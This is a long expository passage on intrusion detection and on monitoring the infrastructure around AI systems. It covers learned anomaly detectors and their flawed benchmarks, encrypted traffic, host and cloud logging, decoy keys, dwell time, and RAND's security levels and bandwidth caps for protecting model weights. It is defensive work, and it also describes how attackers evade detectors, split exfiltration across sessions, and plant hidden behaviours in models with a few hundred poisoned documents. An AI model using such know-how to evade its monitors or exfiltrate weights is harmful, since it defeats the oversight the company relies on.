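Researchers kept using the data for many years, often in a processed form called KDD Cup 1999. In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. A detector that recognised a few very common records could therefore get most of the answers right.

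### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many detectors that used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, but few companies relied on them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, the designer of Bro, argued that this was because intrusion detection differs from the tasks at which machine learning usually succeeds.

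A spam filter learns from huge numbers of messages labelled as spam or legitimate mail, then decides which group a new message resembles more, a task machine learning does well. An anomaly detector has examples of normal activity but few or none of the attacks it has to find, because attacks are rare and new ones haven't happened yet. It has to treat anything unlike its examples as suspicious, which would work only in a "closed world", where the examples include everything normal. If designers train it on known attacks instead, it will mostly find similar attacks, as signatures already do.

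Errors in intrusion detection are also unusually harmful. If an online shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A spam filter's owner can let some spam through so that the filter rarely discards real mail. An intrusion detection system can't safely favor either kind of error, because false alarms can overwhelm the analysts and a single missed attack could let someone steal the company's model weights.

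Normal traffic varies more than many designers expect. The mix of applications, the length of connections and the volume of data can all change abruptly within minutes or hours. Averaging over a longer period makes traffic look steadier, but it can hide an attack. A machine that opens 500 connections in ten seconds is opening 50 a second. Averaged over an hour, the same burst adds about 0.14 a second, which probably no one would notice.

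Good test data is scarce because companies rarely share real traffic, which contains private and confidential information. Removing that information may also remove details needed to detect attacks. Simulated traffic avoids the privacy problem but can contain accidental clues about which traffic is an attack, as the DARPA data did.

Sommer and Paxson's last major concern was how analysts interpret alerts. A signature usually names the attack, but an anomaly detector may report only that a connection scored 0.93, and the analyst has to find out what was unusual and whether it matters. That often depends on the organisation's policy, which a detector cannot learn from traffic alone.

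They still thought machine learning could help detect intrusions, and they advised designers to choose a specific kind of attack, explain why the chosen data should reveal it, and study the false alarms by hand. The system-call detector in the DARPA tests fits this advice well. Better tools could reduce the scarcity of data and the lack of explanations, but the rarity of attacks is harder to get around because it is inherent in intrusion detection.

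### How learned detectors score an event

Neural networks improved greatly after 2010, and many newer detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Developers train it on normal traffic until it rebuilds that traffic accurately. Because the compressed form cannot hold every detail, the network learns the regularities of normal traffic and tends to rebuild unfamiliar traffic badly. The detector uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

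Suppose a detector describes each minute of a server's traffic by the volume of data sent, the number of new connections and the average packet size, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

| Traffic | Input | Rebuilt version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary minute | 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.017 |
| A bulk upload | 0.90, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.34 |

To score the upload, the detector squares the three differences, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, to get 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09. The average of these squares is 0.113, and its square root, 0.34, is the score. The staff might set the threshold at 0.05, a little above the highest score for normal traffic in the training period. The upload would then raise an alert, whether it was a theft or an unusually large backup.

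Kitsune, which Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues published in 2018, works on this principle. For each packet, it calculates 115 statistics about recent traffic, such as how much data the sender and receiver have exchanged. It divides these among several small autoencoders, and a final autoencoder combines their errors into one score. Small autoencoders need little computing power, so Kitsune can run on a cheap device.

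A provenance graph records how the events on a computer led to one another. Each program, file and network connection is a point in the graph, and each event is a line between two points. If a program reads a stolen credential in the morning and a program it started sends data out in the evening, the graph connects the two events.

Kairos, a detector that Zijun Cheng and colleagues presented in 2024, learns to predict what kind of event will occur between two points, given what happened around them earlier, and assigns a probability to each kind. When an event occurs, Kairos gives it a score of −ln(p), where p is the probability it had assigned to that kind of event, so less likely events score higher.

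For example, when an inference program uses a weight file, the network might give a 95% probability to a read and 0.2% to a write. A read then scores −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, and a write scores −ln(0.002), or about 6.2. The write's high score makes sense because the program may be tampering with the model. But a thief's program also reads the file, and that read might score only 0.05.

Kairos therefore divides time into short periods and looks for rare files, programs or addresses that connect several suspicious periods, instead of judging each event in isolation. An internet address that no machine had contacted before could be one such connection. The graph of linked events gives an analyst more information than a score does, which partly answers Sommer and Paxson's complaint about unexplained alerts.

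Neither detector needs examples of attacks. Both assume that no intruder was active during the training period.

### Flawed datasets, other networks and drift

Papers on learned detectors often report accuracies above 99%, and many of these figures come from one dataset, CICIDS2017. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made it by simulating the activity of 25 users over five days and attacking the network on four of those days. A program then grouped the packets into flows, each one a conversation between two machines, and calculated about 80 statistics for each.

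Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen checked this process in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) and found errors at almost every stage. For instance, the program often ended a flow too early and treated the last few packets of a connection as a separate flow. Some of these extra flows carried an attack label although they contained nothing hostile. In correcting the process, the team rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

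Maxime Lanvin and colleagues later found duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and a port scan not labelled as an attack in CICIDS2017. They showed that correcting the errors changed the detectors' measured performance. Another audit, *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (2022), found similar problems in the dataset's larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When part of an attack is labelled as normal, a correct alert on that part counts as a false alarm.

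A test can be too easy even when its labels are correct. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune on a recording of an attack by the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The attack was so conspicuous that a simple statistical rule based only on how often packets arrived did at least as well as Kitsune's autoencoders. Each of the 30 papers the team reviewed from leading security conferences also had at least three of the ten methodological faults they checked for.

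A detector also has to work on networks other than the one it learned from. Marco Cantone, Claudio Marrocco and Alessandro Bria tested this in *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) by training four kinds of classifier on CICIDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and corrected versions of both. The classifiers were nearly perfect on test data from the same dataset as their training data, but mostly no better than chance on data from a different one, except on a few attacks. They had apparently learned features of a particular network and of how its traffic was recorded, much as a program trained on the DARPA data could have learned the numbers 126 and 253.

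This result applies mainly to detectors that learn from labelled attacks. An anomaly detector normally trains on the network it will protect, which avoids part of the problem. But even a single network changes as people install new software and use it in new ways, a process called drift.

*AnoShift* (2022), by Marius Dragoi and colleagues, used ten years of traffic recorded at Kyoto University to measure the effect of drift on anomaly detectors. Detectors trained on data from 2006 to 2010 did worse on later years, and worst on the last two, 2014 and 2015. The traffic came largely from honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, so the decline may be larger or smaller on an office network or an AI cluster.

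A much smaller change could still overwhelm the analysts. If a software update on a cluster with 50 million events a day raised the false positive rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, false alerts would rise from about 5,000 a day to 50,000. The staff can retrain the detector on recent data, but, like any profile that keeps learning, it may then classify an intruder's activity as normal. AI companies probably face this choice often, because new models and software keep changing what their servers do.

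### Recent tests on unseen attacks

Researchers can simulate an unknown attack by leaving a whole category of attacks out of the training data and testing whether the detector still finds it. Mohanad Sarhan and colleagues did this for each category in turn in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2023). Their classifiers detected most of the omitted categories well but did badly on some, usually those whose traffic statistics differed most from the attacks in the training data. In 1998, too, systems found new attacks that resembled old ones and missed the rest.

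Detectors that use provenance graphs face a harder test because they usually learn only from normal activity, so every attack is new to them. Published papers nevertheless reported almost perfect results. *Sometimes Simpler Is Better* (2025), by Tristan Bilot and colleagues, rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and found nine shortcomings that prevented such results in practice.

Loose definitions of a correct alert have inflated some scores in this field. Some studies counted harmless files and programs as part of the attack if they were within two steps of it in the graph. Hundreds of harmless items could then be counted as correct alerts, even though an analyst would have had to investigate them all.

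Bilot and colleagues also built Velox, a much simpler neural network that performed well compared with the more elaborate systems and needed less computation. This is encouraging for companies that want to run a detector on thousands of machines. However, the recordings used in this work come mainly from DARPA exercises, in which hired teams attacked computers running staged or scripted activity. McHugh's question about whether the normal activity is realistic therefore applies here too.

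Holm's 17% is not directly comparable with the results for learned detectors, because Holm counted attacks that triggered a rule, whereas the newer studies count flows, files or programs and use different data. A high score on an unseen category of simulated attack does not show what share of real zero-days a detector would find at a false alarm rate that analysts could handle.

### Attackers who know the detector

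Most of these tests use attacks recorded before the detector existed, so the attackers could not adapt to it. An attacker who knows how a detector works can make malicious activity look normal to it, whether it uses signatures, statistical profiles or neural networks. In the 1998 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues found that a small change to a known attack sometimes caused a particular system to miss it.

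Sommer and Paxson thought most attackers would not make the effort to evade a learning system, since they could choose an easier target. That assumption is reasonable for a company that faces mainly opportunistic attacks, but less reassuring for one whose model weights are valuable enough to justify months of an attacker's work, or whose own model has access to the monitoring rules.

Trying to look normal usually limits attackers, who may have to work more slowly or give up some actions. A second sensor that records different things can limit them further. So can a fixed rule, such as a list of the weight files each program may read, because it applies however normal the program's behaviour looks.

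## Encrypted traffic, cloud services and containers, 2010–2026

Since 2010, network sensors have become unable to read much of the traffic they monitor, as websites and internal services have switched to encryption. Google made it the default for Gmail in January 2010, and from 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt gave small sites free certificates. Most of this traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which prevents sensors from matching signatures such as Snort's rule for phf against the text of a request.

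### What a network sensor can still record

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on keys. The client's first message, called the ClientHello, lists the encryption methods the client supports and usually names the website it wants. Older versions of TLS left most of the handshake unencrypted. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, encrypts most of it, including the server's certificate, but normally leaves the ClientHello readable.

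A sensor at the cluster's border could therefore still learn a good deal about the 60-gigabyte upload from server 17:

| Visible detail | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Addresses | The destination is new to the cluster |
| Timing | The connection began 45 seconds after the file read and lasted 16 minutes |
| Volume | About 60 gigabytes went out and very little came back |
| Handshake | The destination's name and the client's list of encryption methods |
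| Name lookup | Server 17 asked for the address of that name just before it connected |

The list of encryption methods can help identify the program that made the connection. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) compared the ClientHello messages of four major browsers and 104 other products. Apart from eight pieces of unwanted software built with the same toolkit, no two products had the same combination of settings. If the inference program on server 17 always sends one combination and the upload began with another, a different program probably made the connection. This evidence is weak because unrelated programs may use the same TLS library, and a program can copy another's settings.

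The destination's name is also becoming harder to read. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies an internet standard that hides it. The client obtains a public key, typically through the DNS lookup, uses it to encrypt the real ClientHello, and places the result inside an outer message that names only the hosting provider. An observer can see which provider the client is using, but not which of the provider's sites.

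Rescorla and colleagues point out that a site's name can still leak through an unencrypted lookup or an IP address that only that site uses. But lookups can be encrypted, and many sites share an IP address. A company can still log every lookup if it makes all its machines use its own name server, although a program that already has the IP address doesn't need to look it up.

### Decryption at a gateway

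A company can read encrypted traffic by routing it through a gateway that decrypts it. When server 17 connects to an outside site, the gateway answers in the site's place, opens a second connection to the real site, and passes data between the two connections. The gateway creates a substitute certificate for each site and signs it. Server 17 accepts the substitute because the company has installed the gateway's certificate on the server. An analysis module can then search the decrypted data for attack signatures or for the file format of model weights.

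The first drawback is weaker encryption. Durumeric and colleagues analysed nearly eight billion handshakes at three large internet services. Of the connections that passed through such gateways, 62% were less secure than they would have been without one, and 58% had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept them later. The team also tested 12 corporate products. Eleven of them left connections open to known attacks under their default settings, and five had severe faults, such as failing to check certificates correctly.

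Those tests date from early 2016, before TLS 1.3, and current products may well be better. But one problem comes from the design, because server 17 checks only the gateway's certificate and depends on the gateway to check the real site's. In *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises organisations that need inspection to make sure their products check certificates properly.

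The gateway also holds passwords and private data in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. It needs enough computing power to decrypt and re-encrypt everything, and it can interrupt the service if it fails. Some programs accept only one certificate and won't connect through the gateway, so staff have to exempt them. If a thief encrypts the file before sending it, the gateway removes only the outer layer of encryption and still can't read the file.

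Inside its own data centre, a company using some older TLS settings could give a passive sensor a copy of the server's long-term private key to decrypt recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 prevents this by using temporary keys, so someone who steals the long-term key can't read past connections. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) call this property forward secrecy and say it can disrupt companies' monitoring of their internal networks.

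NIST's *Build Implementation* describes two passive alternatives that NIST and several vendors demonstrated in a laboratory. In one, a central system gives the server and the decrypting device the same key pair, which the server uses for a limited period. Anyone who obtains that key pair can read all the server's traffic from that period. In the other, software on the server copies each connection's separate key. A stolen key exposes only one connection, but a company with 2,000 new connections a second would have to store about 173 million keys a day.

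These methods suit traffic to servers the company runs. Server 17's upload goes to someone else's server, so the company would need a gateway or a sensor on server 17 itself.

### Flow records

A flow record contains a connection's addresses, times and byte counts but not its content, like the record of server 17's upload. Routers have been able to produce these records since the 1990s, when companies used the data mainly to manage capacity.

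If a 5-gigabit link carries 2,000 new connections a second and each connection's record takes 100 bytes, a day's records fill about 17 gigabytes, compared with 54 terabytes for all the packets. Busy routers can save more by examining only a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. The upload from server 17 contains about 40 million packets of 1,500 bytes each, so roughly 40,000 would be in the sample. A connection of ten packets has only a 1% chance of appearing, so sampling can easily miss the theft of a password, which can fit in one packet.

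Flow records can reveal bulk transfers, scans and programs that contact the same address every minute, whether or not the traffic is encrypted. They can't distinguish a stolen model from a backup of the same size. Malicious traffic is also harder to recognize when it goes to a familiar destination. According to Elastic, the Hugging Face intruder used ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, to control its software.

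A sensible compromise is to keep flow records for all traffic and decrypt only where the content is likely to show whether the traffic is malicious. Some services don't need a separate decryption gateway because they already decrypt requests to answer them. A package mirror, for instance, can log which package each machine requested.

### Sensors on the machines

As encryption spread, companies put more of their sensors on the machines themselves, where data has to be readable before a program can use it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which became common after about 2013, are host intrusion detection systems that continuously send records of programs, files and connections to a central service. Analysts can search the history of thousands of machines and remotely stop a program or disconnect a machine.

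An intruder might use a malicious dataset to gain control of a data-processing worker. If the worker then starts a command shell, which it never does when converting files, an endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensor records the shell and the program that started it. A rule that detects workers starting shells then raises an alert.

EDR can't record activity on a device where it can't run. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the Google-owned security firm Mandiant lists hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and network devices such as routers as examples. Its investigators found intruders who copied a virtual machine's disk directly from the storage layer. An EDR sensor inside the virtual machine would not have recorded the copying, because the intruders never logged in to the machine.

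On Linux, many newer sensors use eBPF, a feature that lets administrators run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. Falco, an open-source detection tool, can attach eBPF programs to system calls. When an application opens a file, for example, the eBPF program copies the details into a buffer. Falco reads the buffer, adds the name of the container involved, and compares the result with its rules. If events arrive faster than Falco can read them, the buffer fills and some are lost.

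A container is a package of software that runs separately from others on the same machine but shares the machine's kernel with them. One copy of Falco can therefore watch every container on a machine without a sensor inside any of them. In the example, the shell reads a file at 11:02:31 containing the worker's Kubernetes token, a credential for giving instructions to the cluster. Falco can record that read and the file's name, which Forrest's system-call profiles don't include. It doesn't record the intruder's use of a copied token from a machine without Falco.

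Some sandboxes give each workload its own kernel for better isolation. A sensor on the host can then observe much less of what happens inside, so the company may need another sensor within the sandbox, where the workload might interfere with it.

### Logs from Kubernetes, the cloud and the identity service

The intruder next sends requests to other services, which keep their own logs. An intruder who controls only the worker normally can't alter those logs.

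Kubernetes can keep an audit log of requests to its control interface, including the account, action, object and source address. The standard software logs nothing until administrators set a policy for what to record. At 11:03:05 the intruder uses the token to list the cluster's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, which the audit log can record. However, Kubernetes often delivers a secret to a container as a file, and a program that reads the file makes no new request, so the log has no entry for it. The log can also record that someone opened a shell in a container through Kubernetes, but not what they typed.

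Among the secrets is a key for the company's cloud account. At 11:04:40 the intruder uses it to create a second key, in case staff cancel the first. This request goes through the cloud's control plane, the interfaces for creating and changing machines, permissions and networks. Amazon's CloudTrail log records such requests by default, though entries often take several minutes to arrive. It doesn't record reads of individual files in cloud storage, which can number in the billions, unless the company pays for additional logging. Without that logging, a company that keeps model weights there could have a complete log of permission changes but no record of who downloaded the weights.

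Another secret is an engineer's password. At 11:09:15 the intruder uses it to sign in to the company's source-code service, and the identity log records the time, the address and any second check, such as a code sent to a phone. If the intruder had stolen a session token instead, there might have been no sign-in to record. A service issues this token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each request. Mandiant reports that these tokens often stay valid after the user logs out and can be used without triggering an alert about the second check. The source-code service's log may still show the token in use from an unfamiliar address.

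### Short-lived containers and shared credentials

Each log identifies the intruder differently:

| Time | Log | Recorded identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:02:10 | EDR | Process 4127 on machine 8 |
| 11:02:31 | Falco | Container 7f3a |
| 11:03:05 | Kubernetes audit log | Account "converter" |
| 11:04:40 | Cloud control-plane log | Account "data-pipeline" |
| 11:09:15 | Identity log | The engineer |

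If 300 workers use the "converter" account, the account name doesn't show which worker the token was stolen from. Several teams may share the cloud account, and the engineer was asleep at the time. Elastic warns that after an intruder takes over a worker, the intruder's commands may appear under a legitimate account. Tracking one person across several accounts was a similar problem for DIDS in 1991, but its users logged in to fixed machines.

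Containers may last only minutes. If the company keeps 300 worker containers running and replaces each one every four minutes, it creates 108,000 containers a day. A network address that passes straight from one container to the next is used by 360 of them in that time. To trace a suspicious packet, an analyst needs a record of which container had the address at that moment, and a clock error of a few minutes could lead the analyst to the wrong one. The container's files usually disappear with it, so evidence that a sensor hasn't already sent elsewhere is lost.

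Separate credentials for each workload make requests easier to trace. Recent versions of Kubernetes can issue a short-lived token to each pod, a group of containers that run together, and add the pod's name to the audit record. An analyst can then trace the token to the pod that received it, although the record can't prove that this pod sent the request. A container that exists for four minutes is also too short-lived to have its own profile. A detector can build one profile for all containers that start from the same software image, just as Denning's model gave new users a template.

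### Central log analysis and ATT&CK

No single log contains the whole intrusion, so companies send their logs to the SIEM software described earlier for central analysis. A SIEM rule can link an unexpected read of a token to use of the same account from a new address within ten minutes. Elastic recommends linking data from sensors on the machines with Kubernetes and cloud logs in this way. Its published rules include one that detects an Amazon access token used from several addresses, and others that detect key or identity requests from previously unseen sources.

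Such rules still produce false alarms, because a new office or a change of cloud region also creates new addresses. They depend on every log arriving, and Mandiant has found that intruders sometimes clear logs to hide what they did.

Many teams use ATT&CK to decide which rules to write. ATT&CK is a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE first published in 2015. It groups techniques by the intruder's immediate goal, which it calls a tactic. Reading the worker's token, for example, falls under the technique "Unsecured Credentials" and the tactic "Credential Access". The technique's entry applies whichever program the intruder uses, so it is more general than a signature for one piece of malicious software. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

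A team can label each rule with the technique it is meant to detect, then look for techniques that have no rule. A company with rules for 80% of the techniques may still detect far fewer than 80% of intrusions. "Valid Accounts", for example, includes almost any use of a stolen login, but one rule about logins from abroad could be enough to mark it as covered. The catalogue is also based mainly on behaviour that someone has already observed and reported.

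### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks useful but has no legitimate purpose. In 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, used the same idea when he filled an account with fake documents about missile defence. The documents kept an intruder connected long enough for the authorities to trace the call.

Today a company might create a cloud key with no permissions and leave it in a worker's settings file. An intruder who finds the key has to try it to learn what it can do. The cloud service refuses the request but logs it, and a rule alerts the staff. The rule should respond to use of the key, not to reads of the file, because backup programs routinely read files.

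Decoy keys have a low false positive rate because no normal program should use one. Suppose a company has five intrusions in a year and the intruder tries a decoy key in one of them. The company's own security scanner, which tests any keys it finds, sets off two more alerts. Only one alert in three is real, and the decoys miss four of the five intrusions. But on a hypothetical cluster with 50 million events a day, two false alerts a year is about one per nine billion events. The cluster's ordinary sensors raise about 5,000 false alerts every day, whereas the decoys raise only three alerts in the whole year, few enough for staff to investigate each one thoroughly.

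Decoys can't replace other sensors. An intruder who already has a working credential may never look for another, and an insider may know which credentials are fake. Staff also have to keep a private list of the decoys, or a colleague may find one and try to use it.

### Dwell time and who notices first

In the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, meaning how long intruders went unnoticed, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden remote-access program that intruders often install on network devices, averaged 393 days.

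The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, despite the sensors and logs now available, they learned of the break-in from an outside organisation (34%) or from the attackers (14%), who usually told them in order to demand money.

These figures cover only Mandiant's cases. The sample's dwell times are biased upward because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never hire an outside investigator, and biased downward because undiscovered intrusions are missing. The size of neither bias is known. Mandiant also sells security services, and its report bases the figures on more than 500,000 hours of work, which doesn't show how many companies are in the sample.

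The median dwell time also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose five investigations find dwell times of 2, 5, 11, 20 and 60 days, with a median of 11. Adding two espionage cases of 122 days each raises the median to 20, although nobody has become worse at detection. Mandiant's report suggests that something like this happened in 2025, when espionage rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's announcement of the report, Kutscher (2026) instead says the longer median probably reflects intruders' growing skill at evading defences. The published medians are consistent with both explanations.

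Some intrusions also move much faster than the median. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. A team like the one at the supercomputing centre, with about 1,500 alerts per person per day, would find this hard to do unless it could automatically isolate a machine when the evidence is strong.

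Mandiant considers the common 90-day limit on logs too short for slow intrusions and recommends keeping network devices' administrative logs for at least a year. Storing 393 days of raw events from the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 machines would take about 850 terabytes. Flow records from its 5-gigabit link would take about 7 terabytes over the same period, so the company could keep them for years even if it had to delete most of the other data.

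## What must be watched around an AI system, 2024–2026

Flow records, host sensors and cloud logs work much the same way at an AI company as at a bank. But until 2024, AI companies had little published advice on how to protect model weights or monitor workloads that run their own code. Much of the later advice builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for which the US research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies.

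### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main monitoring added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Records of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit, and searches for stray copies of the weights |
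| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection, manual review of samples, integrity checks and decoys |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | Logs protected by hardware, and an alert on any communication outside a short list of understood uses |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Frequent, thorough inspection of devices (most other additions concern isolation) |

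At SL3, the anomaly detector looks for jumps in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, unusually long connections, and large amounts of model output that isn't readable text. RAND recommends that it add up each user's activity over many sessions, and the activity of all users over the same period. Otherwise an attacker could split one large extraction across many small sessions or fake customers.

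An anomaly detector needs a closed world, according to Sommer and Paxson, and real networks are not closed. For SL4, RAND proposes building a closed world around the weights. The company permits only a few kinds of communication, and staff investigate anything else until they can add it to the permitted list or treat it as a breach. RAND accepts that this may not be feasible for all of a company's systems. It is more plausible for a weight store with one narrow interface than for a research cluster where people try new software every day.

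RAND also recommends that staff at SL4 continually test the isolation with a harmless program that tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. This is a more demanding version of the daily test event described earlier, because it checks the barriers as well as the alarm.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND recommends fake weights as a decoy, but notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. It describes its lists as information for security teams, not a standard for companies to comply with.

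### Requirements, recommendations and practice

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA), with partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, non-binding guidance for organisations that run models developed by someone else. The agencies recommend isolating the weights, logging the model's inputs, outputs and errors, and preparing to cut off suspicious users quickly. They also advise organisations to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. In May 2025 the NSA and several of these partners added non-binding advice on protecting the data used to train and run models.

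NIST has taken longer to produce specific guidance. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI systems, including overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. US federal agencies have to use the control catalogue, but the catalogue and the framework are voluntary for most private companies.

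*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also uses the overlay format. The preliminary draft of March 2026 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a developer could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from a non-profit task force, and no law requires anyone to follow it.

Some laws cover weight security in broad terms. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law prescribes a particular sensor or a limit on outgoing traffic.

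Developers' own commitments are somewhat more specific. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels from about RAND's SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect model weights from most attackers but not the most sophisticated. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind that standard and, according to Semafor, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

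It is hard to tell how well practice matches these documents. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer that does this fails to meet even SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The two accounts may concern different companies or dates, and the speaker notes that nobody publicly states the actual levels.

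### Seven assets and their sensors

The guidance rarely specifies a sensor for each machine. The table below pairs the breaches described in earlier sections with the sensors most likely to record them, and lists the ordinary work that could cause a false alarm.

| Asset | Breach to expect | Sensor that would record it | Normal activity that resembles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight store | Someone copies a model's files | The store's access log, and flow records at its network boundary | A new release going to hundreds of servers, or a backup |
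| Inference server | A program reads another model's weights or sends data to a new address | A host sensor for the read, and a network sensor for the egress | Engineers moving a model to a different server or supplier |
| Data-processing worker | A malicious file takes control of the worker | A host sensor that records newly started programs | A converter starting a helper program for a rare file format |
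| Package mirror | Someone inserts a harmful package, or a workload uses the mirror as a way out | The mirror's request log, signature checks, and a network sensor on its outside connection | Many machines installing unfamiliar packages after an update |
| Orchestrator | An intruder lists secrets or starts a container with excessive permissions | The audit log of its control interface | Automatic scaling, or a night-time software release |
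| Identity service | An intruder uses a stolen password or token | Sign-in and token logs | An engineer travelling, or a scheduled job moving to another region |
| Code sandbox | The workload reaches a file or machine outside its limits | A host sensor outside the sandbox, and a network sensor at its edge | An assigned security test, or a model trying to repair a failed installation |

Theft of model weights is the clearest case of a breach that resembles normal operation, because thieves and inference servers both read the model from the weight store. When a company releases a one-terabyte model to 500 inference servers, 500 terabytes leave the store in one night. A thief's extra copy adds 0.2%, too little to trigger an alarm based on volume. Counting copies works better. If the orchestrator has assigned the model to 500 servers and the store's log shows 501 complete reads, staff need to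 explain the extra read. Some extra reads will come from servers that crashed and loaded the model twice.

This check depends on having few legitimate ways to read the weights, because a large read from the store is weak evidence of theft where researchers have full access. At SL3, RAND would let even authorised researchers use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and would allow at most 20 people to make copies. It acknowledges that popular debugging software and much research on how models work internally need full access to the weights.

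An intruder might want to change a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that this risk has received too little attention and that no framework comparable to RAND's covers it. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A hash check like Tripwire's can detect a change to a finished weight file, but not harmful examples that entered the training data, because the company then computes its reference hash from the already compromised model.

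Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In network monitoring, downloading a large dataset that contains those documents looks like any ordinary download. They therefore recommend keeping auditable records of the data's origin, testing the finished model, and protecting the machines and their logs from tampering.

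### How long a theft takes

Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect, which is their size. The minimum time for a transfer is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A company can impose such a limit with a bandwidth cap, a maximum speed for all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights. The cap works without detecting an attack. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that it still works if an intruder controls the software and every detector fails.

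A cap on upload speed gives staff time to respond. Nearly 80% of Server 17's 60-gigabyte upload had gone by the time an analyst had spent ten minutes checking the alert. With a cap of 1 megabit a second, the upload would take five and a half days instead of 16 minutes, and only 75 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the file, would leave during those ten minutes.

The company has to adjust its volume alarm for the cap. At 1 megabit a second, server 17 would take 22 hours to reach the earlier scheme's 10-gigabyte threshold, long after the file read had dropped off the correlation module's ten-minute list. On a slower network, the alarm therefore needs a lower threshold, and the module needs to keep events on its list for longer. Running totals over weeks, for each destination and for the whole cluster, can also reveal a theft that never looks large on any one day.

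A cap only delays a theft, so its value depends on how soon someone notices. Mandiant's median dwell time is 14 days, long enough for an intruder to take about 150 gigabytes, or 15% of the model, at 1 megabit a second. Its median for espionage cases is 122 days, long enough to take about 1.3 terabytes, which is more than the whole model. To protect the weights from a patient spy, the company needs a much lower cap or much faster detection.

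RAND proposes much lower caps. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights, in an environment limited to a total output of less than 1% of the weights' size a year. RAND's example is a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. At SL4, hardware limits all continuous output from the protected machines to, for example, 5% of the weights' size a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 12.7 kilobits a second.

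RAND's examples are not all consistent. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month and have the whole terabyte in 20 months, far faster than 1% a year. The quotas are reasonable protection against one dishonest researcher, but the total across all accounts also needs a limit.

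### Compressed weights and small secrets

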